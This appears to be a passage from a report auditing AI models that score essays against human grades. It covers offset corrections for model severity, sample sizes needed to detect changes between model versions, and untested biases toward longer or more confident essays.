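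Several remedies reduced error in tests that the author added after the planned study. Subtracting a model's average difference from human scores, measured on 100 essays, reduced its typical error on new essays from 191 points to 160, averaged across the models. Measuring the difference on only 10 essays reduced the error to 167. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. The correction cut this to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The correction removes a model's overall leniency or severity but not its errors in ranking the essays.

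Rescoring 20 essays under both versions would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. The human scores on the Brazilian essays came from unknown graders on practice websites, so the corrections bring a model closer to those graders' scores, which may not be accurate.

An AI judge's severity, like a person's, affects cutoffs and trends, but it cancels out when the same version scores every response to a prompt and training uses only the differences between scores. The upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 would do little harm to such training if it had changed only severity. The small change in correlation with human scores, from 0.51 to 0.53, is consistent with that, but two versions can have similar correlations with human scores and still reward different features.

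The audit didn't measure whether the models gave higher scores to longer or more confident essays of the same quality. An AI judge trained on human preferences may have the same biases as the people it replaces, and it would apply them to every response it scores. Before replacing its raters, a developer could give them and the AI judge the same pairs of answers, one short and correct and the other long and wrong, and count how often each chooses the wrong answer.
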